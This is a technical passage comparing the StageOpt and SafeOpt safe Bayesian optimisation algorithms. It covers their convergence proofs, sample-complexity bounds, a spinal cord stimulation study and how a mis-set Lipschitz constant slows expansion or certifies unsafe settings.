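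In the optimisation stage, the utility function's β affects only the efficiency of the search, because the safe set depends on the safety functions' intervals. An engineer can therefore reduce β without making any test less safe, which helps because the theoretical values can cause too much exploration, according to Stenger and colleagues. They also cite a benchmark on ten simulated controllers in which GP-UCB did slightly worse than two alternatives, including expected improvement. StageOpt's users can switch to another rule without changing the expansion stage. Sui and colleagues tried expected improvement and probability of improvement in their own tests and saw little difference.

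GP-UCB can't replace the expansion stage, however. Sui and colleagues tested this in 2015 with Safe-UCB, which applies GP-UCB inside the safe set from the start and lets the set grow as a by-product. Across 100 random functions with 100 seeds each, the best setting it found was worse on average than SafeOpt's. In some runs it got stuck at a local optimum, because expansion required tests at low-reward points near the boundary, which GP-UCB rarely chooses. StageOpt tests them because its expansion stage doesn't use utility to choose points.

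### How SafeOpt combines the two purposes

SafeOpt considers expanders and possible maximisers together at every step, rather than in separate stages. The possible maximisers are the safe points whose upper bound on utility is at least as high as the best lower bound anywhere in the safe set. If the confidence intervals contain the true values, the best safe point must be among them. SafeOpt then tests whichever expander or possible maximiser has the widest interval. In the multi-constraint version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, a point's width is its largest across the utility function and all the safety functions. A user can stop the search once every width is at most ε, and SafeOpt then recommends the safe point with the highest lower bound on utility.

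The best lower bound in the table of utilities is 0.8, at A. All three settings have upper bounds above that, so any of them could be the maximiser. SafeOpt would test C because its interval is the widest, at 2.0, even though C has the lowest predicted utility and B has a higher upper bound. SafeOpt narrows the intervals of all the possible maximisers, while GP-UCB concentrates on those with the highest upper bounds. Sui and colleagues give this as the reason StageOpt tested noticeably better settings in their illustrated example. This advantage comes from GP-UCB rather than from the separation into stages, and an algorithm that alternates between expansion and optimisation could also use GP-UCB for its optimisation tests.

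SafeOpt tends to work in phases, although it isn't programmed to. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that the most uncertain points usually lie on the edge of the safe set at first, so SafeOpt almost only explores. Once tests near the boundary return values close to the safety limit, it alternates between expanders and possible maximisers. In a run of 30 drone experiments, SafeOpt first tested controllers very close to the initial one, then spread out across the safe region, and finally tested a finer set of controllers around the best one.

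The joint rule is still in use. Castell Blasco and Bouton used it for their antennas, and Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) adopt it in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* for problems such as clinical trials, where safety depends on a comparison with standard care.

### Reasons to separate the stages

SafeOpt compares the width of a utility interval with the width of a safety interval, and these may be in different units. Suppose a robot gripper's utility is its gripping force, and its motor must not overheat. One setting has a utility interval 5 newtons wide, and another has a safety interval 3 degrees wide. SafeOpt tests the first because 5 is greater than 3. If the engineer had recorded the force in kilonewtons, the width would be 0.005 and SafeOpt would test the second. StageOpt never makes this comparison, and Sui and colleagues present it as well suited to problems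 where utility and safety have different scales.

Berkenkamp and colleagues had already suggested a simpler remedy, which is to rescale the data or to scale each width according to the prior variance of its kernel. Suppose the kernel amplitudes are 10 newtons and 2 degrees. Dividing each width by its amplitude gives 0.5 for the force and 1.5 for the temperature, and these ratios stay the same if the units change. The SafeOpt software package rescales widths this way by default.

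Rescaling only partly solves the problem. The result depends on amplitudes that the engineer had to guess before the search, and a rescaled width measures how much uncertainty remains but not how useful it would be to remove it. StageOpt also has this problem when there are several safety functions. Its expansion stage compares their widths and applies the same ε to all of them, so an engineer with limits on both temperature and pressure would have to rescale there too.

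A second reason is that utility and safety may need different measurements. Sui and colleagues suggest that in a clinical trial, the experimenter could ask the patient only whether the stimulation is comfortable during the first stage, and assess its benefit, which takes longer, in the second. This makes each expansion test quicker. However, the optimisation stage then starts with no information about utility, whereas StageOpt as written measures both at every test and can use the earlier results.

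Separation also helps when people can compare two options but can't score them. The standard model of such data gives the probability that a person prefers x_1 to x_2 as

1 / (1 + exp(f(x_2) − f(x_1))).

The probability of preferring x_1 is 0.5 if the two utilities are equal, 0.73 if x_1 is better by 1, and 0.95 if it is better by 3. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every utility would not change the probabilities. There is no natural way to compare an interval for f based on such answers with an interval for a temperature. StageOpt can keep its expansion stage and replace GP-UCB with an algorithm designed for preferences. The safety functions still need numerical measurements, because the guarantee relies on them.

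SafeOpt can still be used with preference data. Sui and colleagues ran both SafeOpt and StageOpt on the simplest version of the problem, in which each answer compares the current setting with the previous one.

### The cost of expanding first

The expansion stage is designed to certify every setting it can reach, including those with poor utility. If this takes 80 tests and the experimenter can run 100, only 20 are left for optimisation. If the experimenter can run only 60, the optimisation stage never begins. A smaller T_0 leaves more tests for optimisation, but the safe set may then be too small to contain a good setting.

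The problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows, because there are more boundary points to measure. A safe region 10 grid points wide in every direction has 2 boundary points with one parameter, 36 with two, and 488 with three.

In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause show that StageOpt can test points near the safety limit even when the maximum is already known to be safe. They compared StageOpt and SafeOpt with a method that expands the safe set only towards promising settings, using 40 random functions of one parameter and 10 of two parameters. StageOpt and SafeOpt both had a larger average shortfall per test than this method, and the gap was clearer with two parameters. The objection to unnecessary expansion therefore also applies to SafeOpt, although SafeOpt at least includes possible maximisers among its candidates from the start.

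These tests were unfavourable to StageOpt because they used the same function for utility and safety. Points at the safety limit therefore had the lowest utility of any safe points, and StageOpt could not benefit from avoiding differences in scale between the two functions. In many machines, however, the fastest or most aggressive settings perform best and are also closest to failure. A search on such a machine has to learn the boundary near the best setting anyway, so less of the expansion stage is wasted.

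Expanding first also means accepting poor results along the way. This hardly matters on a test bench, where only the final setting counts, but it matters when each test is a patient's treatment for the day. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to some safe methods in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by taking sequences of actions. These methods guarantee a good result only at the end of training and may perform arbitrarily badly until then. The paper's own method limits the total shortfall over the whole run.

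A compromise is to end expansion early by hand. The SafeOpt package has a threshold setting that stops the algorithm from expanding from points whose uncertainty is already low enough. It also has an option to choose the next test by GP-UCB inside the safe set. A user can run the normal search while expansion seems worthwhile and then switch to GP-UCB, which is close to StageOpt but doesn't fix the length of the expansion stage in advance.

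### Tests on random functions

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on artificial functions of two parameters, each between 0 and 1, on a grid of 25 × 25 points. They drew the utility and safety functions at random from GPs with Matérn kernels, and gave the safety functions one tenth of the utility function's amplitude. They ran three scenarios:

- one safety function, with numerical measurements of utility;
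- three safety functions with length scales of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, with numerical measurements of utility;
- one safety function, with only preferences between successive settings.

Each scenario used 30 combinations of functions, and each algorithm started from 10 random safe seeds per combination, which makes 300 runs of 100 tests each. The two performance measures were the size of the safe set and the highest true utility among the points tested so far. StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt reached an optimal point sooner.

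StageOpt and SafeOpt performed similarly on the problem with one safety function where the constrained expected improvement method of Gelbart and colleagues failed to find the best point. The comparison therefore supports safe methods in general but gives no reason to prefer StageOpt's separate stages.

One limitation of the main comparison is that StageOpt's expansion stage did not use the ε rule. It stopped when the safe set had not grown for 10 tests, or after 80 tests at most. This rule is practical, but the convergence guarantee does not cover it. The safe set can stop growing before it is complete, because repeated measurements may be narrowing an interval that will soon certify more points. For example, if the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and β = 2, it takes about 25 tests of one point to bring its lower bound to within 0.1 of the average measurement. If the next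 expansion needs that accuracy, a 10-test limit ends the stage too early.

The plots leave out the first 40 tests, on the grounds that the two algorithms expand the safe set similarly in those tests. Since the recorded utility is a running maximum, the curves at test 40 still reflect earlier successes, but they don't show which algorithm found a good setting first. That matters to engineers who can run only 30 or 40 tests, like the 30 in the drone run.

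The safe regions were also fairly small. Sui and colleagues set each safety threshold half a standard deviation above the function's mean. If the values are roughlyGaussian, about 31% of the 625 points (193) pass one such threshold. With three independent functions, about 3% (18 points) pass all three. The actual figure was probably higher, because a run needs a seed well above all three thresholds. A small region takes fewer evaluations to explore, and Sui and colleagues remark that StageOpt quickly identified the reachable safe set in most scenarios. The experiments therefore seldom combined a large safe region with a small budget, the conditions under which StageOpt is weakest.

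The difference in amplitude put SafeOpt at a disadvantage unless it rescaled its widths, and Sui and colleagues do not say whether it did. With amplitudes that differ by a factor of ten, an unscaled SafeOpt would choose most of its early tests based on uncertainty about utility. StageOpt's advantage might be smaller against a rescaled version.

### Spinal cord stimulation in one patient

Sui and colleagues also tested StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient (someone with paralysis in all four limbs) in 564 gripping trials over 10 weeks. In each trial, a 32-channel electrode array delivered one stimulation pattern. The preference version of StageOpt chose the patterns, and the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes for each pattern.

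StageOpt tested no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, so expansion took between 53% and 71% of all the trials. A curve fitted to the utilities of the tested patterns rose clearly above the utility of the physician's best choice only after about 400 trials. For most of the study, the typical pattern was no better than the one the physician had already found.

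The study shows that the method can work with a real patient for weeks, using comparisons instead of scores, and can find patterns that perform well for that patient. The safety record is encouraging but cannot establish a very low risk. Even if every trial had carried the same independent risk, 564 safe trials in a row would be compatible with a risk of up to about 0.5% per trial, at 95% confidence. The later trials add less evidence than the earlier ones because the search by then stayed within a region it had already explored. Only the physicians' judgement confirms that the safe region was complete.

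The reason the results improved is less clear. Ten weeks of gripping practice and stimulation might have strengthened the patient's grip whatever patterns StageOpt chose. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a static environment, which here means that the patient's condition and responses do not improve over time. If they did, later patterns would score better than earlier ones of equal quality, and comparing them with a fixed value for the physician's best pattern would exaggerate the benefit of the search. A control group could have shown how much patients improve without StageOpt. The study also tested no other search method, so it cannot show that StageOpt did better than SafeOpt would have, or than a physician would have with 564 trials.

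A single patient can still provide a better comparison. Avery and colleagues study cases where safety depends on how a patient would have done under standard care, which nobody can observe while the patient receives another treatment. They use earlier standard-care data to estimate that outcome as an interval, because a single predicted value could hide violations. When conditions drift, their method returns to standard care at every other step to keep the data current. They tested it on simulated chemical reactions and film ratings, not on patients, but the same precaution would suit a stimulation study. If the researchers had retested the physician's best pattern at intervals throughout the ten weeks, they could have used any rise in its score to estimate the patient's general improvement and separate it from the benefit of the new patterns.

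## The convergence proof and where it uses the Lipschitz constant

StageOpt stops expanding the safe set when every expander's interval is narrower than ε. This rule is useful only if expansion stops after finitely many tests and the safe set is then complete. Sui and colleagues prove both in one theorem, and a second theorem covers the search for the best utility.

### The two theorems

The expansion theorem assumes a finite set of settings D, a safe seed with at least one point, and a kernel with prior variance of at most 1 everywhere. Each safety function g_i has norm at most B (read here as a bound on the norm itself) and Lipschitz constant L_i. Let t* be the smallest positive integer for which

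t* / (β_{t*}² γ_{nt*}) ≥ C₁ (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1) / ε², where C₁ = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²).

Here |R̄_0(S_0)| is the number of settings in the reachable safe set for perfect accuracy (ε = 0), and n is the number of safety functions. The information gain has the index nt* because each test measures all n functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe, and after t* expansion tests the safe set contains all of R̄_ε(S_0).

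The right-hand side is fixed before the search begins. The left-hand side grows with the number of tests as long as β²γ grows more slowly than t. Since ε appears squared, halving it makes t* at least four times as large.

For the optimisation stage, let Y be the smallest positive integer for which

(4√2 / √Y) · (B√γ_Y + σ√(2γ_Y(γ_Y + 1 + log(1/δ)))) ≤ ζ,

where B, σ and γ now refer to the utility function. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the Y optimisation tests has a utility within ζ of the best in the expanded safe set. The expression in brackets is √γ_Y times the scaling factor β, so Y is roughly 32β²γ/ζ².

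The proof of the second theorem bounds the average shortfall of the Y tests. If the average is at most ζ, at least one test has a shortfall of at most ζ, but the theorem does not identify which, and the noisy readings may not reveal it. Berkenkamp and colleagues' parallel theorem for SafeOpt with several constraints has almost the same bound as StageOpt's expansion theorem and covers the specific setting that SafeOpt recommends.

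The formula for β_t gives intervals that hold with probability 1 − δ for one function. To make the intervals for n safety functions and the utility function all hold together with that probability, the user can replace δ with δ/(n + 1) in each formula. With three safety functions and δ = 0.05, this raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 4.4, which has little effect on β_t.

### From an uncertified point to a certified one

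The central lemma formalises the earlier argument that expansion cannot stop while reachable points remain uncertified. With a single safety function, if part of R̄_ε(S_0) is still uncertified, then at least one uncertified point x′ must be a single step away from the safe set. Otherwise, applying the reachability operator repeatedly to the safe set would add nothing, so the set would already contain everything reachable from the seed.

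The rest of the argument takes four lines and assumes that the confidence intervals hold:

1. Because x′ is one step away, some safe point x satisfies g(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
2. The upper bound u_t(x) is at least g(x), so u_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. This makes x an expander, and StageOpt may test it.
3. StageOpt keeps testing the expander with the widest interval. Once they are all narrower than ε, l_t(x) is greater than u_t(x) − ε, and therefore greater than g(x) − ε.
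4. It follows that l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, so the growth rule certifies x′ at the next update.

Suppose that g(x) = 1.0, x′ is 0.4 from x, L = 2, h = 0 and ε = 0.1. The expression in line 1 is 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.1, so x′ is reachable. If the interval at x runs from 0.60 to 1.30, the upper bound gives 1.30 − 0.80 = 0.50, so x is an expander. The lower bound gives 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, so x′ is not yet certified. Further tests might narrow the interval to between 0.93 and 1.02. The lower bound then gives 0.93 − 0.80 = 0.13, and x′ joins the safe set.

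The proof uses the same L in the target (line 1), the optimistic test for expanders (line 2) and the certificate (line 4), and it needs all three to match. If the certificate used L = 3 while the target still used L = 2, certifying x′ would require a lower bound of 1.2 at x, which no number of measurements could provide because the true value there is 1.0. If only the optimistic test used L = 3, x would stop being an expander as soon as its upper bound fell below 1.2. Its lower bound might still be 0.75 then, too low to certify x′, and StageOpt would no longer measure x to expand the safe region. The GP-only rule has no L, so a narrow interval at x does not guarantee any particular lower bound at x′, and line 4 fails.

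The lemma would hold with any fixed limit on how far g can fall between two points, not only L · d(x, x′), if the algorithm used the same limit in all three places. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces L · d(x, x′) with the function's norm times a distance calculated from the kernel, √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))). For the Matérn kernel used earlier, with κ = 1, this distance is 0.66 between points half a length scale apart, so a function with norm 2 can fall by at most 1.31 between them. The Lipschitz constant implied by the same norm bound, √3Bκ/ℓ, would allow a fall of 1.73. The user no longer has to guess a separate L, but the certificates now depend on the norm bound.

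The four lines require the confidence intervals to hold and the same number L to appear throughout, but they don't require g to be L-Lipschitz. Only the safety proof uses the Lipschitz property, in the step from a certificate at x to the true value at x′. If L is too small, StageOpt still expands to its target, but the target may contain unsafe points.

### A gap in the proof for several constraints

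Sui and colleagues write out the lemma for one safety function and state the theorem for n of them. With several functions, line 1 gives one safe point for each constraint, and these points may differ. StageOpt's definition of an expander requires a single point that could certify x′ for every constraint, so line 2 no longer follows.

The earlier example with settings a and b on either side of x′ shows that this can make the theorem false. If the true values of g_1 at a and g_2 at b are both 1.2, x′ is reachable at accuracy ε = 0.1. But neither a nor b is an expander, so if they are the only other settings, expansion ends without certifying x′.

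The four lines hold for each constraint separately under Berkenkamp and colleagues' looser definition. StageOpt could adopt that definition without changing anything else.

### What one step costs

In line 3, an interval has to become narrower than ε. The simplest way to achieve this is to test the same point repeatedly. The average of m independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√m, so an interval of β standard deviations on each side has width 2βσ/√m. To reach width ε, the number of readings must be about

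m = (2βσ/ε)².

With σ = ε = 0.05, this is 16 readings for β = 2 and 64 for β = 4. Doubling β therefore quadruples the number of readings each step needs, which is why the cautious theoretical values of β slow expansion so much. A GP usually needs fewer repeats, because tests at neighbouring points also narrow the interval.

### From single steps to t*

The proof bounds the number of tests needed for the whole expansion by using the fact that a test at a point with a wide interval gives a lot of information. A test at x_t gives ½ log(1 + σ_{t−1}(x_t)²/σ²) of information about g, and the interval there is at most 2β_tσ_{t−1}(x_t) wide. When the prior variance is at most 1, the squared width is at most C₁β_t² times the information from that test. The total information from t tests cannot exceed γ_t, so the squared widths at the tested points add up to at most C₁β_t²γ_t.

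Sui and colleagues apply this to a period in which the safe set does not grow. Upper bounds never rise, so no new expanders appear during this period, and the widest interval can only shrink. After T tests, its width is therefore at most √(C₁β²γ/T), and it falls to ε after about C₁β²γ/ε² tests. By the lemma, the safe set then either gains at least one point or is already complete.

While the intervals hold, the safe set stays inside R̄_0(S_0), and each period of growth adds at least one of the |R̄_0(S_0)| settings. There are therefore at most |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1 periods, including a final one without growth. Multiplying this bound by the length of a period gives t*.

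### Evaluating the bound

The artificial tests of StageOpt had a noise variance of 0.0025 and a grid of 625 points. Suppose that κ = 1, 300 of the settings are reachable, ε = 0.1, β = 3 and γ = 20. Then C₁ = 8/log(401) = 1.33, and

t* = 1.33 × 301 × 3² × 20 / 0.1² ≈ 7.2 million tests.

The experiments used 100 tests per run. At one test a minute, 7.2 million tests would take almost 14 years. If we fix the number of tests at 100 and solve for ε, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of only about 27, for a function whose values typically lie within 1 of zero, so it guarantees nothing useful about how complete the safe set was in those experiments. The optimisation theorem, with the same β and γ and with ζ = 0.1, adds another 576,000 tests to the 7.2 million.

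Even 7.2 million is too low, for two reasons. One is the formula for β. It comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, who set the noise variance in the GP slightly above 1, whatever the real noise. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out, the formula requires this setting to be at least 1. StageOpt uses the real noise variance, 0.0025 in these experiments. For small values, Fiedler and colleagues give a different formula. When the GP has the correct noise level, it becomes

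β_t = B + √(2I_t + 2 log(1/δ)),

where I_t is the information from the tests so far.

Low noise no longer shrinks the second term, which is above 6.3 at I_t = 20 before δ is included. Under StageOpt's formula with δ = 0.05, β = 3 corresponds to a norm bound B of about 2.65. With the same B and δ, the other formula gives a β of 9.4, which makes t* about ten times as large. The earlier example with σ = 0.1, in which a lower bound falls between tests, would also need a larger β.

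The other reason is that the condition uses β and γ at time t*, not after 100 tests. A single test yields 3.0 units of information at this noise level, and seven tests far enough apart to be almost independent would yield 21. After millions of tests, γ will be much larger than 20.

How fast γ grows also determines whether t* is finite. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and d parameters, *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) bounds this growth by t^{d/(2ν+d)}, up to a logarithmic factor. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) cites a newer result without that factor. Since β² grows with γ, β²γ grows roughly as γ².

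The drone experiments used ν = 3/2. With two parameters, γ² then grows no faster than about t^{4/5}, so the condition is eventually met. With three parameters, the upper bound on γ² is proportional to t, which no longer guarantees a finite t*. The older rate that Chowdhury and Gopalan cite does not guarantee a finite t* even for two parameters.

On a fixed finite grid, repeated tests of the same points add information only logarithmically, so a finite t* always exists if β grows slowly enough. In the method of Tokmak and colleagues, β contains the square root of a sum of squared noise bounds, with one term for each test. Unless the noise vanishes, β² grows at least in proportion to t, so the left-hand side of the condition stays bounded. They do not show that β grows slowly enough to guarantee a finite t*.

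### Smaller bounds from the same assumptions

Much of the 7.2 million arises because the proof allows a full C₁β²γ/ε² tests every time the safe set gains a point, as if the search had to start learning again. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, avoid this in a method for robots that explore places with unknown obstacles by adding up the squared interval widths over the whole search. If every test takes place where the interval is at least ε wide, each contributes at least ε² to a total that cannot exceed C₁β²γ. The number of tests is therefore at most C₁β²γ/ε², about 24,000 with the numbers above.

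Prajapat and colleagues note that this holds for any rule that tests only where the width is at least ε. StageOpt's expansion stage meets that condition because it stops when every expander's interval is narrower than ε. Before checking whether to stop, StageOpt would only need to reapply the growth rule until the safe set stops growing, which takes no measurements. With that change, the factor of 301 is unnecessary.

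An even simpler count gives a lower number here. With β fixed at 3, nine tests of one setting make its interval narrower than 0.1, and StageOpt does not need to test it again during expansion. The total for 300 settings is therefore at most 2,700 tests. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a similar count to show that its exploration phase is finite, and notes that convergence is faster in practice because each observation also reduces uncertainty at neighbouring states.

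| Way of counting | Formula | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| StageOpt's theorem | C₁(\|R̄_0(S_0)\| + 1)β²γ/ε² | 7.2 million |
| Total information over the whole search | C₁β²γ/ε² | 24,000 |
| Repeated tests of each setting | \|R̄_0(S_0)\| × (2βσ/ε)² | 2,700 |

All three rows use β = 3, and the first two use γ = 20. The last count is lowest because the grid is coarse. Making the grid ten times finer in each parameter would multiply the number of settings by about a hundred, and the first and last counts would rise by about the same factor. The middle count would change little, because neighbouring settings on a fine grid provide almost the same information.

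*Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) points out that a trivial algorithm can also achieve a bound proportional to the number of settings divided by ε². This algorithm measures every known safe point to a fixed accuracy, expands the set with the Lipschitz constant, and then does the same for the new points. Its guarantee is at least as good as StageOpt's, even though it does not choose its tests cleverly. The theorem therefore cannot show that choosing uncertain expanders saves any tests, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

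The theorem shows that expansion can't stall forever while a reachable point remains uncertified, at least with one safety function and valid confidence intervals. It also shows that expansion takes longer when the required accuracy is high, the confidence intervals are wide, or the function takes many measurements to learn. An engineer cannot use it to decide how long to make the expansion stage. Sui and colleagues set T_0 = t* in the theory but not in their experiments.

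### The Lipschitz constant in t*

L affects t* only through |R̄_0(S_0)|, the number of settings that the search could certify with perfect knowledge. It does not appear in C₁, β, γ or ε. In the one-dimensional example with g(x) = 1.1 − x and settings 0.05 apart, the search can reach 22 settings when L = 2 but only 20 when L = 4, because each certificate covers a shorter distance. If β and γ stay the same, the right-hand side of the condition falls by about 9%, so the theorem gives a smaller t* for the larger L.

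A larger L lowers the bound t* because there are fewer points to find, but the bound does not account for each certificate also adding fewer points. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* describes a function that stays just inside the safety limit over a long stretch. An algorithm like SafeOpt may have to test most of the settings on such a function one after another, particularly if L is too high. Overestimating L can therefore reduce t* and shrink the safe set while slowing the search.

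## What happens when the Lipschitz constant is too large or too small

The growth rule divides a safety margin by L to get a distance, so the pace of expansion depends on the value of L that the user supplies before the first test. Sui and colleagues call the Lipschitz assumption "quite mild" because many common kernels satisfy it automatically, but an engineer can know that some constant exists without knowing which value to enter.

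### A constant that exists and a constant that is known

Every function on a finite set of settings has a Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope between any two settings. If g drops from 1 at one setting to −1 at the next, 0.05 away, L = 40 covers that drop. StageOpt's theorem assumes a finite set, so its Lipschitz assumption restricts the safety function only by requiring a particular value of L. Fiedler and colleagues make this requirement explicit in their first assumption, that the function is L-Lipschitz and L is known.

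Berkenkamp and colleagues note in their theory that a continuously differentiable kernel yields only Lipschitz functions. In their advice on implementation, they say that choosing a suitable constant is challenging, and warn that a wrong one can make the search too cautious or lead it to test unsafe settings.

On a continuous range of settings, some kernels do not guarantee that a finite Lipschitz constant L exists. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, shows that a Lipschitz kernel guarantees only that its functions change by at most a multiple of the square root of the distance between points. For example, under the Laplace kernel, exp(−d) for points a distance d apart, a function with norm 1 can change by 0.14 over a distance of 0.01, a slope of 14. Over a distance of 0.0001 it can change by 0.014, a slope of 141. The possible slope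 keeps growing as the distance shrinks, so no single L covers all functions with norm 1.

### Calculating L from the norm bound

For smoother kernels, the norm bound B implies a value of L. The calculation starts from an inequality that holds for every kernel:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ‖g‖ · d_k(x, x′), where d_k(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

Here ‖g‖ is the norm of g, and d_k is the distance defined by the kernel. As Fiedler explains, the difference g(x) − g(x′) is the inner product of g with the function k(·, x) − k(·, x′), whose norm is d_k(x, x′). An inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms.

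Take the squared exponential kernel, a popular choice for very smooth functions:

k(x, x′) = κ² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the ordinary distance between x and x′.

Since 1 − exp(−u) is never more than u,

d_k² = 2κ² (1 − exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))) ≤ κ²d²/ℓ².

So d_k is at most κd/ℓ, and every function with norm at most B satisfies the Lipschitz condition with

L = Bκ/ℓ.

With B = 10, κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.2, this gives L = 50. The bound for the Matérn kernel used for the drone has an extra factor of √3, which raises L to 87.

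A Lipschitz constant of 50 is the smallest that covers every function the norm bound allows, but the function that reaches this slope is unusual. It climbs from −6.1 to 6.1 over a distance of 0.4, although the amplitude κ is only 1. Under the GP prior, the slope at any given point has a standard deviation of κ/ℓ = 5, so a slope of 50 is ten standard deviations from the mean. In general, the formula sets L at B standard deviations of the prior slope.

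The gap is even wider if the user sets B higher than necessary. A single bump of height 1 in the shape of this kernel has norm 1, and its steepest slope is 3.0. If the user sets B to 10, the resulting Lipschitz constant is more than sixteen times too large for that function. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, describe this worst-case constant as "typically very large, and prohibitive for expansion".

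Like the later scenario method of Tokmak and colleagues, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) avoids L by replacing L · d with the norm bound times d_k. In the present example, this barely lengthens the steps. From a point whose lower bound is 1 above the threshold, the rule with L = 50 and the rule with d_k both certify points up to 0.0200 away, to three significant figures. The two rules differ noticeably only over distances comparable to the length scale, and with B = 10 no single step is that long.

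### How an overestimate slows expansion

Suppose that g falls in a straight line with slope s and meets the threshold at a distance r from the edge of the safe set. The true margin at the edge is then s·r. If measurements bring the lower bound to within ε of the true value, the lower bound exceeds the threshold by s·r − ε, and the growth rule extends the safe set by that amount divided by L. The remaining distance is

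r′ = r − (s·r − ε)/L.

The search cannot get closer to the boundary than ε/s, because the true margin there is only ε and the lower bound may show none of it. Subtracting ε/s from both sides gives

r′ − ε/s = (1 − s/L)(r − ε/s).

Each step therefore multiplies the excess distance by 1 − s/L. The table shows how many steps it takes to reduce the excess to a tenth. The last column is based on 16 readings per step, the figure calculated earlier for β = 2 and a noise level equal to ε.

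| Constant used | Excess left after one step | Steps for a tenfold reduction | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = s | none | 1 | 16 |
| L = 2s | 50% | 4 | 64 |
| L = 5s | 80% | 11 | 176 |
| L = 10s | 90% | 22 | 352 |
| L = 20s | 95% | 45 | 720 |

When L is a large overestimate, the number of steps is roughly 2.3 L/s, so it doubles when L doubles. In a mobile network where each test takes a day, testing would take about two months with L = 2s and almost a year with L = 10s.

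The values in the table are somewhat high because tests at neighbouring points share information, the early steps start with a wide margin, and the safe set can grow before the lower bound is within ε of the true value. The safe set must still expand in many short steps, each possible only after a lower bound rises.

### Where expansion stops on a grid

With a continuous range of settings, an overestimate would only delay expansion. SafeOpt and StageOpt choose from a finite set, usually a grid, and there a large L can stop the search altogether. If neighbouring settings are a distance Δ apart, the search can certify the next one only if (g − h − ε)/L is at least Δ. Once the intervals are as narrow as ε, expansion past a setting can therefore fail as soon as

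g − h < ε + LΔ.

StageOpt's artificial tests used 25 settings per parameter on a range from 0 to 1, so Δ = 1/24. With ε = 0.05, the required margin is 0.13 for L = 2 and 0.88 for L = 20. If the true slope is 1, the search with L = 2 leaves a strip 0.13 wide uncertified along the boundary, while the search with L = 20 leaves a strip 0.88 wide, which is most of the width of the domain. From a seed with a margin of 0.8, the search could expand easily with L = 2 but not at all with L = 20.

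The worst-case constant from the norm bound would have made those tests impossible. Sui and colleagues drew their safety functions at random from a GP on 625 settings. The squared norm of such a draw is a sum of 625 squared independent standard normal variables, so the norm is close to √625 = 25. For one of their safety functions, which had a length scale of 0.2, the squared exponential formula gives L = 125κ and LΔ = 5.2κ. A Matérn kernel with the same length scale would give a larger constant. The threshold was half a standard deviation above the mean, so a setting would need a value about 5.7 standard deviations above the mean to certify its neighbour. Fewer than one value in a hundred million is that high. The safe sets in the experiments did grow, so either the constants were far smaller than the norm implies or the certificates did not depend on them.

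A finer grid lowers the required margin but adds settings. With L = 20, the spacing must be 0.0025 to bring LΔ down to 0.05. That spacing gives 401 settings for one parameter and about 161,000 for two, compared with 41 and 1,681 when L = 2. With six parameters, the finer grid would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ settings, and the computer would have to update a confidence interval at every one after each test.

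Tokmak and colleagues encountered this problem in simulated robots. They first trained a controller for each robot, then changed the simulation and used SafeOpt to find a fixed correction to each control signal. For a running robot with six control signals and a four-legged one with eight, SafeOpt hardly moved from its starting point, even with a norm bound low enough to cause frequent safety violations across the benchmarks. Tokmak and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid. An eight-parameter grid with only five values per parameter has 390,625 settings, and neighbours are 0.25 apart on a range from 0 to 1. The term LΔ is then 0.5 even for L = 2.

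A search that has stalled in this way looks the same in the output as one that has finished. In both cases, either no expanders remain or all of them have narrow intervals, and StageOpt starts optimising. An engineer who sees the safe set stop growing might conclude that the machine has reached its limits when in fact L is too large.

### How an underestimate certifies unsafe points

If L is smaller than the true slope, the step can carry the search past the boundary. With L = s/2, the same straight-line example gives a step of

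(s·r − ε)/(s/2) = 2r − 2ε/s.

This distance exceeds r whenever r > 2ε/s. If measurements are accurate, the safe set extends almost as far past the boundary as the search was short of it, and g at the far end is s·r − 2ε below the threshold.

In the earlier example, g(x) = 1.1 − x, the settings run from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, and the lower bound at the seed rises to 1.0. With L = 0.5, the radius around the seed is 2.0, so testing the seed alone certifies all 41 settings as safe. Of these, 18 are unsafe, and the worst has g = −0.9. No setting remains outside the safe set, so StageOpt has no expanders and starts to optimise at once. If utility increases with x, GP-UCB may soon choose an unsafe setting.

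A slight underestimate can be harmless, because the lower bound is below the true value and this leaves some slack. A step crosses the boundary only if

r > ε/(s − L).

With s = 1 and ε = 0.1, this distance is 1.0 for L = 0.9 and 0.5 for L = 0.8. From the seed, where r = 1.1, the search with L = 0.9 certifies points up to 1.11. The last grid setting in that range is 1.10, which is just safe. With L = 0.8, it certifies points up to 1.25, three of which are unsafe.

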